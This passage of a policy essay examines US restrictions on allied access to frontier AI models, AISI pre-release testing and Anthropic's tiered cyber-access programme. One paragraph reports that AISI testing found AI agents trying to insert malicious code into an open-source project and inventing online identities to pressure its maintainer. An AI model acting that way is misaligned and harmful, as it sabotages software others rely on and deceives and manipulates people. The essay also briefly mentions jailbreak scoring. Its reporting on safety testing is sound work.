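No country makes everything that goes into an advanced AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that coats and etches the silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the finished chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are the main suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need.

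If the United States alone stops selling etching machines to China, a Chinese factory may be able to buy Japanese ones. The American manufacturer then loses a sale with little effect on the factory. American rules cover some foreign products made with American technology, but the United States still needs allied governments to inspect shipments and stop their own companies from servicing machines already in China.

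Cooperating with American export controls on China carries economic and diplomatic risks for allies. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that Japan's 2023 decision to restrict chipmaking equipment was controversial in Tokyo because some politicians and business leaders feared it would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. Park argues that Washington has to offset such harm if it wants the cooperation to last. Access to American models would be a cheap way to do that, because allied customers pay for it. A Japanese minister would find it harder to defend lost sales to China if the United States also refused to sell Japan its best AI.

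There is little sign that the June order harmed cooperation. Axios reports that in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. But they have their own reasons to want secure supplies, and 18 days gave them little time to change a policy. A long exclusion would be a bigger risk to cooperation.

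### A head start for American defenders

The administration's best reason for making allies wait is that a new model may find flaws in American systems that nobody has had time to fix. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also justified the request "because they're American companies" and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

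Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to a few defenders first. A leak or misuse would do the most damage before defenders have made their repairs. This argument supports a short delay better than a long one. After the 30 days of early access that Trump's June order allowed, officials should be able to name specific repairs that need more time.

Keeping AISI waiting is odd, because it tests models for dangerous behaviour and passes on what it learns. In July, while testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found AI agents trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agents had also invented online identities to pressure the person in charge of the project, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. American developers and officials benefit from learning about such behaviour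 early.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this might have been a one-off decision. The White House request, which became public later that month, makes a wider policy more likely. If American testers go first but AISI still gets each model before release, little is lost. But if AISI gets them only after release, it can no longer help catch problems before the public starts using the models.

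Officials might also want time to repair a model's safeguards, as they did in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A high score would be a good reason to pause the model for everyone, not only for foreign users.

### Access as a bargaining tool

The administration also expects allies to earn access. Axios describes a "transactional approach to alliances", in which shared values and security interests are no longer enough and partners have to help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot", criticised Europe for falling behind in business and complained that Britain was not using its North Sea energy resources.

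In principle, access could be a strong bargaining tool. The United States could offer Mythos to a government that tightened its export controls, as it offered to restore Canada's arms exemption in exchange for a change in the law. That demand is closely related to the risk of leakage, but other demands might not be. The Next Web quotes Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who was not speaking for the government, as suggesting that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

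A threat to cut off access works only if an ally believes that it will lose access if it refuses and keep it if it agrees. Suppose that lasting access is worth 100 units to an allied government. If the government is 90% sure that access will last after it makes a concession, it should give up no more than 90 units. If a sudden shutdown lowers its confidence to 50%, that limit falls to 50. The June order showed that the United States was willing to cut allies off, but it also made any promise of access less reliable.

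There is little evidence that the United States gained anything from its allies by shutting them out. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, not to allied governments, and the published parts contain no demand that an ally could have met. Europe decided to join Pax Silica in the same month, but Axios does not report that anyone offered access in return. The Commission also limited what it would trade. Its spokesman said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

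### Whether exclusion extends the American lead

Supporters of restrictions could argue that every foreign user makes it easier for rivals to catch up. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks it fair for security officials to ask whether an open API exposes models to distillation, whether paying customers will find jailbreaks and whether someone will steal a model from a badly protected data centre. The same questions apply to American customers and data centres.

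Graylin and Rosenwasser think that denying technology to rivals does not preserve a lead. They point out that China narrowed the gap in AI during three years of chip controls, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them, so this doesn't show that the controls failed. Their argument is more convincing for allied customers, who are not the main rivals and whose money helps American companies pay for research. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that the largest AI companies will spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would be harder to finance from American sales alone.

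The advantage of exclusive access to a model can also be brief. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. That model scored 78.3% on a test of finding known software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the same test without its safeguards. By October, approved security teams could use Opus 5.5 with some of its safeguards relaxed, so they may have had much of the ability that Anthropic had reserved for American organisations a month earlier.

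Allies may not have a real alternative to American models. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and anyone can download a Chinese model. These may be enough for translating documents or writing ordinary software. But RUSI finds that closed models still have an advantage on the hardest hacking tasks, and ENISA's main alternative to Mythos is another American model, GPT-6 Astra. A second American supplier helps if Washington restricts one company, as it did in June, but not if it restricts them all.

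This dependence strengthens Washington's bargaining position for now, but it also makes a cut-off more harmful to countries the United States wants to protect and gives them a reason to build their own models. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, told Axios that governments will use American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the British and Canadian plans fit his description.

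### Who could use the strongest models in December 2026

By December 2026, most allied customers could use a version of Anthropic's strongest public model, but they still needed special approval for the version with fewer safeguards.

| User | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers in countries that Anthropic serves | Fable 5.2 | Safeguards limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology |
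| Approved security teams | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic checks their identity and security; the US government helps review the highest tier |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, as of September | The EU negotiated access to Mythos 5; it did not yet have Mythos 5.1 |
| AISI | Some new models for testing, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release | Developers take part voluntarily; the White House wants American tests first |

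Nationality matters less in these arrangements than it did in June. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work and does not list nationality among the conditions for applicants. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware and is open to applications from individuals and organisations. Anthropic aims to answer these within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. They need background checks and can have up to 75 users. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and payments between banks, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review each application for this tier together.

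Under these rules, the British bank in London could apply and, if approved, give access to its Chinese analyst. Anthropic's separate ownership rule could still bar the Stuttgart manufacturer. The Indian contractor's employer in Bangalore would need its own approval, plus another for security work on behalf of the Canadian ministry. Anthropic has not said how many foreign organisations it has approved, so it is unclear how much access allies have in practice.

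An exemption from export controls would not by itself give allies access to Mythos, because Anthropic also keeps it from most Americans. The company decides whom to approve and can withdraw access at any time. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous can refuse to supply an allied hospital even when the law permits it.

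The government also influences these decisions informally. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but CBS News reported in September that the framework had not been published (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is therefore unclear whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

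An allied bank that wants to rely on Mythos has to consider both Anthropic and the US government. It can read Anthropic's conditions and improve its security to meet them, but it can't prepare in the same way for an unpublished framework or another letter like Lutnick's.
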